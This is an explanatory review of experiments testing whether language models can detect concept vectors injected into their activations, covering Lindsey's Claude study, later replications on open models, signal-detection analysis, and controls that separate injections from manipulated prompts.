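# Control conditions in tests of AI introspection: telling internal detection from prompt cues and guessing

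## What an injected-thought test measures and what can imitate success

Large language models such as Claude, Llama and Gemma will describe their own inner workings when asked. Introspection research tests whether these descriptions depend on what is happening inside the network, or whether the model would say much the same thing regardless. In an injected-thought test, an experimenter picks a concept, such as bread, pushes the model's internal activity toward it while the model reads a question, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought and what it is about. Lindsey (2026) introduced the test on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, counts at least five research groups that took up the same question within months.

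The basic test compares injection trials, in which the experimenter alters the model's internal activity, with control trials, which use the same prompt but leave that activity unaltered. Detection means reporting that an intervention took place, and identification means naming the injected concept. A correct "yes" is much easier to get for the wrong reason than a correct name, and a model can do far better at detection than at identification. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and raised no false alarms in control trials, but named the exact concept in only 3.3% of trials.

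### How an injection works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. The list passes through a stack of layers (80 in Llama-3.1-70B), each of which computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a shared channel through which the model's components communicate. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the stream of the latest one, so a change at one token can affect everything after it. The model uses the final state of the stream to compute a probability for every possible next token.

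Since layers work by adding to the stream, an experimenter can add to it too. What to add is a concept vector, a direction in the activations that stands for a concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, built theirs from 32 nouns, among them sushi, justice and Zurich. For each noun they ran a prompt asking the model to say something about it, recorded the activations at the noun in a given layer, and subtracted the average over all 32. What remains is whatever sets sushi apart from nouns in general. For most models they then scaled this difference to length one. Injection is a single addition:

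$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the state the model computed at some layer and token, v is the concept vector, α is the injection strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives.

A real state has thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the state at "sushi" is (4, 1, 5) and the average over all the nouns is (1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, 0, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Now the model reads "What do you detect?", which doesn't mention sushi, and its state at some token is h = (2, −1, 0). With α = 2, the next layer receives h′ = h + 2v = (3.2, −1, 1.6). The text is unchanged, but the model's later computations start from a state shifted toward sushi.

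Lindsey found that models typically deny weak injections and produce garbled text when injections are very strong. Experimenters therefore search over layers and strengths. Singh and colleagues report each model's results at the setting where it detected injections most accurately, which favours the models.

### Why researchers inject instead of just asking

Psychologists had reasons to distrust self-report decades before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher-order cognitive processes. Participants were sometimes unaware that a stimulus had affected what they did. People in this position often give a plausible explanation anyway, which psychologists call confabulation. Ferrara, who draws the same lesson for machines, points out that people can even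 fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the outcome of their choice. Self-reports from language models are also suspect because the models' training data contain plenty of introspective talk. As Lindsey notes, this means a model can act like an introspective agent whether or not it is one.

A useful test therefore needs a fact about the model's internals that the experimenter knows but nobody could work out from the text alone. Singh and colleagues use "privileged access" to mean information that nobody could work out from the text alone.

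Some tests of introspection measure a model's activations without changing them. Ji-An and colleagues ran first-person sentences about moral and immoral acts through a model and measured how far the activations pointed along a chosen direction. They split the measurements into two bins and labeled each sentence by its bin. Then they showed the model a series of labeled sentences and asked it to label a new one. Llama-3.1-8B got better at this as the number of examples grew, and they concluded that models can monitor and report a subset of their own activations. This conclusion depends on the assumption that only something with access to the hidden states could predict labels derived from them.

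This doesn't follow, as Singh and colleagues showed with two controls. One of the original directions came from a classifier trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. Labels along that direction nearly amount to answers to "is this act wrong?", which a reader can judge from the sentence alone. So the researchers randomly shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier. This still produces a definite direction in the activations and yields labels in the same way, but the labels no longer follow what the sentences are about. The models' accuracy dropped from well above chance to close to the score for always giving the more common label.

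Ji-An and colleagues had also used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. These involve no moral labels to shuffle. For these components, Singh and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on layer 0, the tokens' lists of numbers before any layer has processed them, averaged over the sentence. The classifier matched or beat the model's own predictions, although its input reflected only which words occur and nothing the model goes on to compute.

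The second control, the layer-0 classifier, is more convincing because it shows that the input was enough to succeed. Failure on a shuffled direction does not prove that the model lacks access to everything else, because such a direction may well have no clear meaning and explain little of the variation in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models report a direction less well in either case.

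Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a subtler label. They gave models questions accompanied by a false claim, such as that Fiat made the Infiniti QX according to Encyclopedia Britannica, and measured how strongly the true and false answers each figured in the activations while the model reasoned. To calculate this measure, called belief dominance, they copied hidden states into a fresh prompt that asked for a description and counted how often the output named each candidate answer. They sorted the scores into low, middle and high. Each model then saw 30 labelled questions, with no explanation of the labels, and had to label the rest.

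Singh and colleagues tried to predict the same labels from the layer-0 representations of just two names. For a question about the capital of France with Rome as the false answer, the classifier received either "France" and "Rome" or "Paris" and "Rome", with nothing to indicate that the question contained a falsehood. Chance is 0.33.

| Accuracy at predicting the label | Llama, true answer | Llama, false answer | Gemma, true answer | Gemma, false answer |
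|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, from 30 examples | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier given the subject and the false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier given the true and the false answer | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The comparison was not quite even because the classifiers learned from 450 questions and the models from 30, so the table does not show how the models reached their answers. It does show that much of the label can be predicted from the names, perhaps because the models know some entities much better than others. A score of 0.54 is therefore not evidence of privileged access.

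Two further results from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues are harder to attribute to regularities in the text. They picked 356 cases in which Llama's and Gemma's internal scores disagreed, and each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. Text regularities alone should not obviously favour a model's own labels, but confirming this would require running the input-only classifier on the same cases. They also injected the false answer's representation while keeping the text constant. Gemma's share of "high" labels for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%. Across both models, the injection moved the average label by 0.52 in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 for an equally large injection of an unrelated entity.

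As this last experiment shows, when an injection changes the answer while the text stays the same, the change came from the activations, and no classifier that works from the input could have predicted it. But this doesn't show how the change reached the answer. Singh and colleagues object that a model could be computing some function of the entities in the question, which the injection simply disturbs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary downstream processing could produce the shift without a separate monitoring process.

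### Other routes to a correct yes

The yes-or-no injection test has the same problem. Its results have at least five possible explanations other than the model detecting a change in its activations.

- The model may be guessing. If it says yes on a fixed share of trials, it will be right on that share of the injection trials. Names can be lucky too: Lindsey found that one variant of Claude Opus 4, when it raised a false alarm, most often claimed to notice "apple" or "elephant", and "apple" happens to be on the concept list of Singh and colleagues.
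- Injection may cause an affirmative bias, a shift toward yes whatever the question is. A model in that condition would also become readier to agree that 1+1=3, which is the control question in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026).
- The model may read its own steered output. A vector for bread makes the model write about bread, and after a sentence or two it can infer from its own text that something is off, as any outside reader could. Lindsey therefore counts a report only if it comes before the first mention of the concept.
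- The prompt may supply cues. It usually announces that a researcher can inject thoughts, and one prompt from Singh and colleagues adds that this happens on 50% of trials. Control trials contain the same words, so cues alone cannot separate the two kinds of trial, but they do hand the model a ready description for any disturbance at all.
- The model may be doing generic anomaly detection, noticing that something is unusual without tracking whether the cause lies in the activations or the input.

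The anomaly explanation is the hardest of these to rule out, because in a test with only control and injection trials, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues made this point and added a third kind of trial to address it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a state passes a threshold. In the toy example above, the state is (2, −1, 0) before the injection, with length 2.2, and (3.2, −1, 1.6) afterwards, with length 3.7. A rule with a threshold of 3 would therefore detect the injection correctly without representing anything about interventions.

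### Separating sensitivity from bias

Good scoring rules out some of these explanations. The hit rate H is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injection. The false alarm rate F is the share of control trials on which it reports one. Both rates are needed because a model that always says yes has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, combines the two. It treats each answer as the result of a comparison: a trial produces some amount of internal evidence, and the observer says yes if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence on the two kinds of trial, in units of its spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual estimates:

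$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the trials apart, and a positive c means it is biased toward answering no. As Ferrara notes, the model that always answers yes gets a d′ of 0.

For an example, take the headline figures from Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials and raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. Since z(0) is minus infinity, a common remedy is to add half a response to each count and one trial to each total. Treating the 20% as 20 trials in 100, this gives H = 20.5/101 = 0.203 and F = 0.5/101 = 0.005. Then d′ = −0.83 − (−2.58) = 1.75, and c is about 1.7. (If anything this d′ is low, because the 20% includes only trials on which the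 model also named the concept.)

A second model with 81% hits and 19% false alarms would have a d′ of 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76, practically the same as the first model's, and a c of 0. The first model gets 60% of all trials right and the second would get 81%, a gap due entirely to the first model's bias toward answering no. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn against percentage correct for this reason. They add that d′ is independent of bias only if the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread on both kinds of trial. Injection may well violate this assumption, given how much detection rates vary from concept to concept.

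The number of control trials also matters, because zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the d′ for Claude would be closer to 1.0. *Did I See It or Think It?* provides a much more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate for Gemma-3-27B, with three false alarms in 972 trials.

The formula removes only a bias that is the same on both kinds of trial, and the vector, which is present on only one of them, may itself change the bias. Running more trials does not fix this. Dong and colleagues show that adding a vector can shift the criterion, c. In their test of when a model should call a software tool, steering Mistral-24B lowered c from 0.39 to −0.13 and raised the share of cases in which it called the tool from 37% to 55%. They chose their vector for this purpose. A vector for bread has no obvious reason to have the same effect, but it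 might. Suppose a model detects nothing and says yes on 2% of control trials, but injection makes it more likely to agree with anything, so it says yes on 20% of injection trials. Its d′ is −0.84 + 2.05 = 1.21, and no calculation on those two rates can distinguish it from a model that detects injections. Telling them apart requires asking the model, under the same injection, another question whose correct answer is no.

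## Control trials and injection trials: the 2025 test on Claude models

The experiment that began this line of work already asked the models such questions. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran it on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and published it in October 2025. It had only two kinds of trial, control and injection, and relied on a few extra checks to rule out other explanations.

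### The procedure

Every trial opens with the same short conversation. The user says they are a researcher who has access to the model's internals, has found patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, and can inject these patterns as "thoughts". The user adds that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and the other half will be control trials. The model's only reply in this opening is "Ok." The user then announces trial 1 and asks "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. Each conversation contains only one trial, so the model is never told whether it was right.

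Lindsey made a concept vector for each of 50 words, including dust, trumpets, algorithms and bread. For each word, Lindsey gave the model a request of the form "Tell me about dust", recorded its activations on the last token before its reply, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. Singh and colleagues instead recorded activations at the noun itself. Because Lindsey's recordings were made when the model was about to talk about the word, a vector for dust may also push the model toward talking about dust, a problem that one of the checks below addresses.

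The injection begins at the blank line before "Trial 1", after the explanation of the experiment, and continues through the question to the end of the model's reply. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread evenly through each model, with 50 trials for each combination, and always injected a vector at the layer it came from.

### What counts as a success

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply succeeded if it was coherent, answered yes, named the injected concept or something close to it, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. Lindsey's instructions to the grader were slightly looser. They allowed a reply to report the thought and name it at the same time, and they listed "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word as an acceptable answer, although it isn't clearly a yes.

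These rules come from Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness, which a model shows if it describes some aspect of its internal state in a way that meets four criteria. The experiment tests some of these criteria much better than others.

| Criterion | What it requires | What the experiment does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Tests it for the yes and for the name, because the experimenter knows what went in |
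| Grounding | The description depends causally on the state, and would change if the state did | Tests it by keeping the text fixed and changing the activations |
| Internality | The influence does not pass through the model's own written output | Tests it by requiring the report to come before the word |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state, and does more than turn the state directly into words | Offers indirect evidence only |

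A reply can identify the injected concept correctly and still include details that the experiment can't confirm. In one example, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters. Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting, which is close enough, but it also described the thought as overly intense. The experiment can't confirm that description, and Lindsey suspects that the model made it up, influenced in part by the wording of the prompt.

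To illustrate the fourth criterion, suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it is likely to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The sentence is true and depends on the internal state, but the model did not need to recognise anything about itself to write it. Lindsey therefore asks a yes-or-no question first. "Yes" is not the injected word, so some intermediate step in the model must turn the presence of "love" into a yes. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment does not locate this step, and that the step might register only one property of the thought, such as its being unusual in context.

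### What Claude did

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best setting, which injected the concept about two thirds of the way through the model. Strengths 2 and 4 were roughly tied. Each setting had 50 trials, so this is about ten successes, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 33%. Lindsey also chose the setting after seeing the results, and the best of many noisy settings tends to look slightly better than it is. None of the production models (the versions Anthropic released to the public) raised a false alarm in 100 control trials.

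The absence of false alarms is striking because the prompt gives a 50% chance of an injection. An observer who believed this and wanted to maximize accuracy would set the criterion c near 0. The figures for Opus 4.1 imply a c of about 1.7, so it answers yes only when the evidence is strong. Its low success rate may therefore reflect a strict criterion as much as an inability to detect injections. Lindsey gave VentureBeat another reason for the low rate, saying the experiment was "on hard mode" because it required something Claude had never encountered in training.

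Opus 4.1 misses weak injections, and it sometimes denies detecting anything even though the vector visibly affects its writing. When the injected concept was ocean, for example, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, responses are about the concept instead of the question. An injection of "vegetables" produced the sentence "fruits and vegetables are good for me." Occasionally, a reply starts with a denial, drifts into the injected word, and then ends with a correction.

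Detection also varied by concept. Lindsey compared famous people, countries, verbs, concrete nouns and abstract nouns, and Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as justice and betrayal. It failed to detect some concepts at injection strengths that were enough for others. An average detection rate of 20% therefore combines concepts that the model detects fairly often with others that it hardly ever detects.

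### The checks

A correct name doesn't prove that the yes was genuine. A model that said yes for no reason and then picked one of the 50 words at random would be right only 2% of the time, but the injected vector is still there, making "bread" a more likely answer. If injection made the model say yes for some irrelevant reason, ordinary steering would then supply the right name, and the reply would look exactly like a success. Lindsey agrees that it isn't surprising for the model to talk about the concept once it has said yes, so the initial yes is what needs explaining.

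A trial counts as a success only if the model reports detecting an injection before it names the injected word. This excludes cases where the model could have inferred the injection from its own output. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. The trial counts as a failure because the model could have relied on its own sentence. A report that comes before the word is good evidence of an internal cause, but it doesn't show what kind, since a bias toward answering yes could also produce one.

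To test for such a bias, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were about the world, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. Injection did not raise the rate of yes answers. Opus 4.1 became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2, which the main experiment used. This rules out the crudest version of the bias, in which the vector turns any no into a yes. But models have firm answers to most of these questions, and a vector too weak to change a firm no might still change an uncertain one. *Introspection or entropy?*, a later re-examination of the experiment on open models, disputes the check.

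The third check tests whether the model claims to detect a thought only because the injected vector pushes it to talk about the concept. A vector for bread, for example, might make the model more likely to mention bread. In the original prompt, claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do that, since a model that says no has no reason to mention bread. Lindsey therefore added a sentence telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detects nothing, so that either answer allows it to mention bread. If the model had been saying yes only to bring up the concept, the rate should have fallen sharply. Opus 4.1 detected the injection in nine of 50 trials (18%), against about ten in the original version.

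With so few trials, the check could easily have missed a modest drop. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic, MIT and elsewhere, tested the same added sentence on two open-weight models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. Both still detected injections at moderate rates without false alarms.

### Other models, and what training changes

Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants of the models, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusing requests. Some often claimed to detect a thought on control trials, although the helpful-only variants of three older models still had far more correct detections than false alarms. He also tested base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained further as assistants. They had fairly high false alarm rates, and none had a higher rate of correct detections than of false alarms.

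*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports exact figures for the same pattern in open-weight models. These results are also easier to interpret because the researchers scored detection separately from identification. The second and third rows of the table show results at an injection strength of 2.

| Version of Gemma3-27B | Yes on injection trials | Yes on control trials | Yes and correct name on injection trials |
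|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5% to 41.7%, depending on strength | 42.3% | not given here |
| Trained assistant | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Trained assistant without its "refusal direction" | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

The base model says yes about equally often whether or not anyone has injected anything.

The last row comes from a test of whether trained models can detect more than they report. The researchers suspected that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts, so they removed the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that is active when the model declines a request. Detection rose by 53 percentage points. They describe the ability as underelicited, meaning that the model has more of it than it normally shows.

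Their figures leave some doubt about how much of the rise comes from greater sensitivity. For the altered model, d′ is 0.35 + 1.45 = 1.8. For the unaltered model, d′ depends on the true false alarm rate, which may be slightly above the measured 0%. If the true rate is 0.5%, d′ is about 1.3, and the change made the model somewhat more sensitive. If it is 0.1%, d′ is already about 1.8, and removing the refusal direction only lowered the criterion. Either case is consistent with the trained model not reporting injections it could distinguish from control trials, but only in the first did the change make it better at distinguishing them.

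The same researchers then looked for the stage of training at which false alarms disappear. They used OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage. The base model often answered yes on control trials, and so did the copy from after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. These false alarms fell to nearly zero only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. When the researchers repeated this training with the preferences shuffled, the resulting model could not distinguish injection trials from control trials.

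In the OLMo experiments, the model after supervised fine-tuning said yes 11.5 percentage points less often on injection trials than on control trials. A concept vector therefore does not necessarily push the answer toward yes. Its effect depends on the model's default answer, and perhaps disturbing the model simply makes it more likely to depart from that default. The same could be true of Claude, because Opus 4.1 says no on every control trial and any departure from that would count as a detection. The 20 unrelated questions are evidence against this explanation only to the extent that the model's no to them was as easy to disturb as its no to the question about injection.

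Lindsey finished these experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers have since repeated the basic test on several open models, though these are not the strongest models of 2026. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used 821 concepts and again found no false alarms in control trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Qwen3-235B detected more injections than the much smaller Gemma3-27B.

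Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) reports a result for Sonnet 4.5 itself, but only for identification. The researchers used a variant of Lindsey's prompt and wrote the claim to have detected a thought into the model's reply, so the model only had to say what the thought was about. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", also a common false alarm for the helpful-only Opus 4. When they injected a concept while the model read the question, it named that concept in most trials. When they injected "lightning", the model said "lightning" only at the point in the reply where the name belonged.

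Because the model had no chance to answer "no", this experiment yields neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Laserson makes the same point in *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?*, writing that the experiment did not test whether Claude can tell an injected thought from one that was already there.

The researchers had developed a way to find, for each word, the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each into a part built from a few of these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of a vector's variance, yet injecting it led the model to name the concept nearly as often as injecting the word's own direction did. The remainder rarely had this effect, even at several times the strength. The model therefore names an injected concept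 largely through the small part of the vector that makes it more likely to say the word. This supports Lindsey's view that naming the concept is the less interesting half of the test.

Outsiders have a hard time checking how well the newest models detect injections, because the test requires access to a model's activations. Shiller (2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and published the results in *LLM Introspection* on December 4. Shiller calls the evidence "fairly messy" and thinks complicating factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. The models most likely to have this ability belong to the leading companies, and Shiller argues that researchers with access to them now have to show that they are different from the open models.

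### What two kinds of trial leave open

Even if all the checks succeed, and Opus 4.1 says yes because of something internal other than a general bias or a tendency to mention bread, the test can't show what the model detected. Altered activations, an unusual state, and a concept that nothing in the conversation accounts for still go together on every trial, so a model would give the same answers whichever one it tracked.

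This affects the criterion of grounding. The experiment shows that the report depends on the model's internal state. But the report has two parts, that there is a thought about bread and that somebody injected it. The second part is about the thought's origin, and the experiment never varies the origin of an unexpected thought.

Lindsey's further results narrow down what the model might be tracking. The simplest candidate is the threshold rule described earlier, which reports an injection whenever the activations are large enough. Adding a vector v at strength α changes the squared length of a state h as follows:

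$$\lVert h + \alpha v\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\alpha\,(h\cdot v) + \alpha^2\lVert v\rVert^2$$

For a random vector the middle term is close to zero, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The last term depends only on the size of the injection. Lindsey injected random vectors as large as a concept vector at strength 8, which makes the last term 16 times what it is for that concept vector at strength 2. If only size mattered, the model should have noticed these random vectors more often than the concept vector at strength 2. It noticed them in 9 of 100 trials, and it noticed smaller random vectors in none.

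Length alone is a poor explanation, and direction matters, because Lindsey found that reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at a strength of 4. Concept vectors might lengthen the state more than random ones do if they point the same way as h, which would make the middle term large. Reversing them would then make this term negative and could shorten the state.

Subtracting the vector for a concept such as bread from the model's internal state does not produce the opposite of bread or any other concept that anyone has identified. On trials with these reversed vectors, Opus 4.1 still reported that something was there, but the words it offered ("mirror", "Pennsylvania") had no discernible pattern. Lindsey thinks such detections may be genuine even if the names are invented, which would mean that the model can detect a disturbance without identifying what it is about.

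Lindsey got a similar result with a less specific question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", which didn't mention injected thoughts. Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one. The injection apparently made the model more likely to call its state unusual, but only two of the 50 replies under injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

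Lindsey suggests that the mechanism may be an anomaly detector, which responds when activations deviate from what is normal for the context. It would have to be fairly sophisticated, since what is normal changes with every prompt. It would also have to exist for some other purpose, because nobody injected concepts into these models during training.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces a circuit in Gemma3-27B that looks much like this. Some components in the layers after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions, and they respond more strongly to larger disturbances. They suppress a second group of components, which otherwise produce the model's default answer, "no." This finding makes it much harder to dismiss Gemma's detections as noise. But because the first group responds to disturbances in many directions, it might respond equally to one that began in the text,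 such as when a strange sentence activates an unexpected concept.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Under Lindsey's definition, a model can count as introspectively aware if it recognises only that a thought is unusual, so an anomaly detector inside the model may be enough. Opus 4.1's statement, "I detect an injected thought", is a stronger claim because it implies that the thought came from outside the model's normal processing. Lindsey also tested whether models confuse injected words with the text in front of them, but that experiment required the model to name a word and copy a sentence, not judge where something odd had come from. To find out whether a model can tell an injected thought from an unusual state caused by text, an experimenter has to create such a state through the text alone, without injecting anything, and ask the same question.

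## Adding trials in which only the prompt is manipulated

Singh and colleagues created such a state in some trials by opening the user's message with a line such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and leaving the model's activations unchanged. The usual announcement about injected thoughts followed, and the model had to say what it detected. A sudden obsession with sushi is odd, so a model that only notices oddities may well report an injection.

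The experiment has two forms. In one, the model chooses between "injected" and "not injected", as in Lindsey's two-condition test. This shows how the model classifies a manipulated prompt when it has no separate answer for prompt manipulation. In the other, the model can also answer "prompt manipulation", which shows whether it can tell where a disturbance came from.

### How the trials work

| Trial | Activations | Prompt | Correct answer of two | Correct answer of three |
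|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Unchanged | Description of the experiment only | Not injected | Control |
| Injection | Concept vector added | Description of the experiment only | Injected | Injection |
| Prompt manipulation | Unchanged | Manipulating sentence, then the description | Not injected | Prompt manipulation |

The researchers wrote 18 templates for the manipulating text and filled them with the same 32 nouns they used for the concept vectors. Some templates describe the model ("You can't stop thinking about sushi"), some give it an order ("Think about sushi constantly"), and some make a claim about the world ("Sushi is life"). The resulting sentences range from puzzling ("The answer to everything is sand") to conventional ("The key to happiness is friendship", which also follows from the templates and the noun list).

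The manipulating text appears in the user's message, directly before the description of the experiment. The same user therefore tells the model "You are obsessed with sushi" and then claims to be able to put thoughts into its mind.

On injection trials, the researchers added the vector at every token of the closing line, "Trial 1: What do you detect?", and stopped before the reply. Lindsey had continued the injection through the reply, but with most of these models this made the output unintelligible. Stopping early loses little, because the researchers instructed the model to begin its reply with a number that stands for its answer. The model writes this number first, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own text. Injecting into the prompt alone had no effect on Gemma-3-27B, even for a neutral request such as "tell me something", so they continued the injection through the reply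 only for that model, as Lindsey had.

The researchers tested five open-weight models: Llama-3.1 in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen-3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. For each model, they searched for the injection layer and strength at which it detected injections best. The search for Llama-3.1-70B covered ten layers, from 2 to 79, and five strengths, from 1 to 8. They ran 500 trials for each of these 50 combinations, or about 16 per concept. They then reran the best combination with 250 new trials per concept, 8,000 in all, which removes most of the advantage from choosing a setting by its results. The prompt-manipulation trials needed no search, and they ran 500 of these per concept.

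The search over layers and strengths affects only the injection trials, because control trials and prompt-manipulation trials contain no vector. Choosing the setting with the most correct reports of an injection therefore also widens the gap between how often the model reports one on injection trials and on prompt-manipulation trials. If a model still fails to separate the two kinds of trial, a badly chosen setting is not the obvious explanation.

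Singh and colleagues wrote every form of the test in two wordings. One is a single instruction that describes the experiment and asks the question. The other, like Lindsey's version, is a conversation in which the model first replies "Ok." The models were sensitive to the wording, and for their main results Singh and colleagues used the one under which a model came closest to Lindsey's findings in the two-answer form. They report that models that reproduced those findings under at least one wording failed the three-answer form.

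### With two answers

Much like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B raised very few false alarms on control trials and reported a fair share of the injections. Singh and colleagues point out that if this were enough for introspection, Llama-3.1-70B would be substantially better at it than the Claude model Lindsey tested. Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported an injection on any kind of trial, so we can't learn much from it either way.

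But the two models that passed also answered "injected" on trials in which only the prompt was manipulated. Control trials with an ordinary prompt would not have revealed this. The near-zero false alarm rate on those trials showed only that the models rarely answered "injected" when nothing had been manipulated.

The figures for Gemma-3-27B are the most striking. It reported an injection on 10.9% of injection trials and on 48.5% of prompt-manipulation trials. The first number is almost the same as the 10.8% that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found for this model with other concepts and a slightly different prompt, so Gemma was not having an unusually bad day. If an experimenter ran equal numbers of both kinds of trial and collected every report of an injection, about 82% of the reports would concern a sentence in the prompt. The sensitivity for telling the two apart, with injections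 as the target, is

$$z(0.109) - z(0.485) = -1.23 + 0.04 = -1.19$$

A negative d′ means that Gemma reports an injection more often when a sentence in the prompt has disturbed it than when a vector has. Its report of an injection is therefore evidence that the sentence, not a vector, caused the disturbance.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Gemma's "injected" means that somebody altered its activations. It is weaker evidence against the idea that Gemma notices something real about its state, because "injected" may be a fair description of a manipulated prompt when the only other option is that nothing happened. The prompt describes injection as putting "thoughts" into the model's "mind". A model that reads "You can't stop thinking about sushi" forms a representation of sushi, and the researcher caused it. The model must also name the concept "you believe I made you think about",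 which fits the sentence at least as well as it fits the vector. A person told that a hypnotist might plant a thought, and then told "you are obsessed with sushi", could reasonably answer that the hypnotist had just tried to plant one.

The two-answer form can't distinguish a model that confuses the two causes from one that tells them apart but uses "injected" for both, while the three-answer form gives the model a separate word for each.

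### With three answers

The prompt now says that the researcher will inject a thought on a third of the trials, manipulate the prompt "to make you talk about a certain word" on another third, and do nothing on the rest. Under the instruction wording, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and answered "injection" too often. Qwen-3-32B was strongly biased towards "control", and Gemma-3-27B also failed. The small Llama-3.1-8B had raised few false alarms when there were only two possible answers, but here its answers seemed random on both kinds of intervention.

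"Failed" can mean several things here, because a three-answer test combines two questions: whether anything happened and, if so, what. Llama-3.1-70B's results under the conversation wording are useful for separating these questions. The first three columns of figures show the model's answers as shares of each kind of trial, and the last two are calculated from those.

| Trial | Answered "control" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" | Reported either intervention | Share of those reports that say "injection" |
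|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% | 34.0% | 34% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% | 77.8% | 52% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% | 45.0% | 38% |

Detection compares how often the model reports any intervention at all with how often it does so on control trials. For injections,

$$d' = z(0.778) - z(0.340) = 0.765 + 0.412 = 1.18$$

and for manipulated prompts,

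$$d' = z(0.450) - z(0.340) = -0.126 + 0.412 = 0.29$$

Llama detected injections moderately well, though it also raised a false alarm on a third of the control trials. It barely detected the manipulated prompts.

Source discrimination is a separate calculation, and it should use only the trials on which the model reported something. On injection trials it blamed an injection in 52% of its reports. On prompt-manipulation trials it did so in 38%. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives

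$$d' = z(0.517) - z(0.384) = 0.043 + 0.295 = 0.34$$

which is slight. Given one report from each kind of trial, the model's answers would name the source correctly about 57% of the time, where a coin would manage 50%.

Comparing only how often Llama answered "injection" would overstate its ability to tell injections from prompt manipulations. It gave that answer on 40.2% of injection trials and 17.3% of prompt-manipulation trials, which gives a d′ of 0.69. But about half of that comes from Llama's failure to report most prompt manipulations at all, which left it few chances to mislabel them as injections. Llama also answered "prompt manipulation" more often when the researchers had injected a vector (37.6%) than when they had manipulated the prompt (27.7%), which shows how weak its labelling is.

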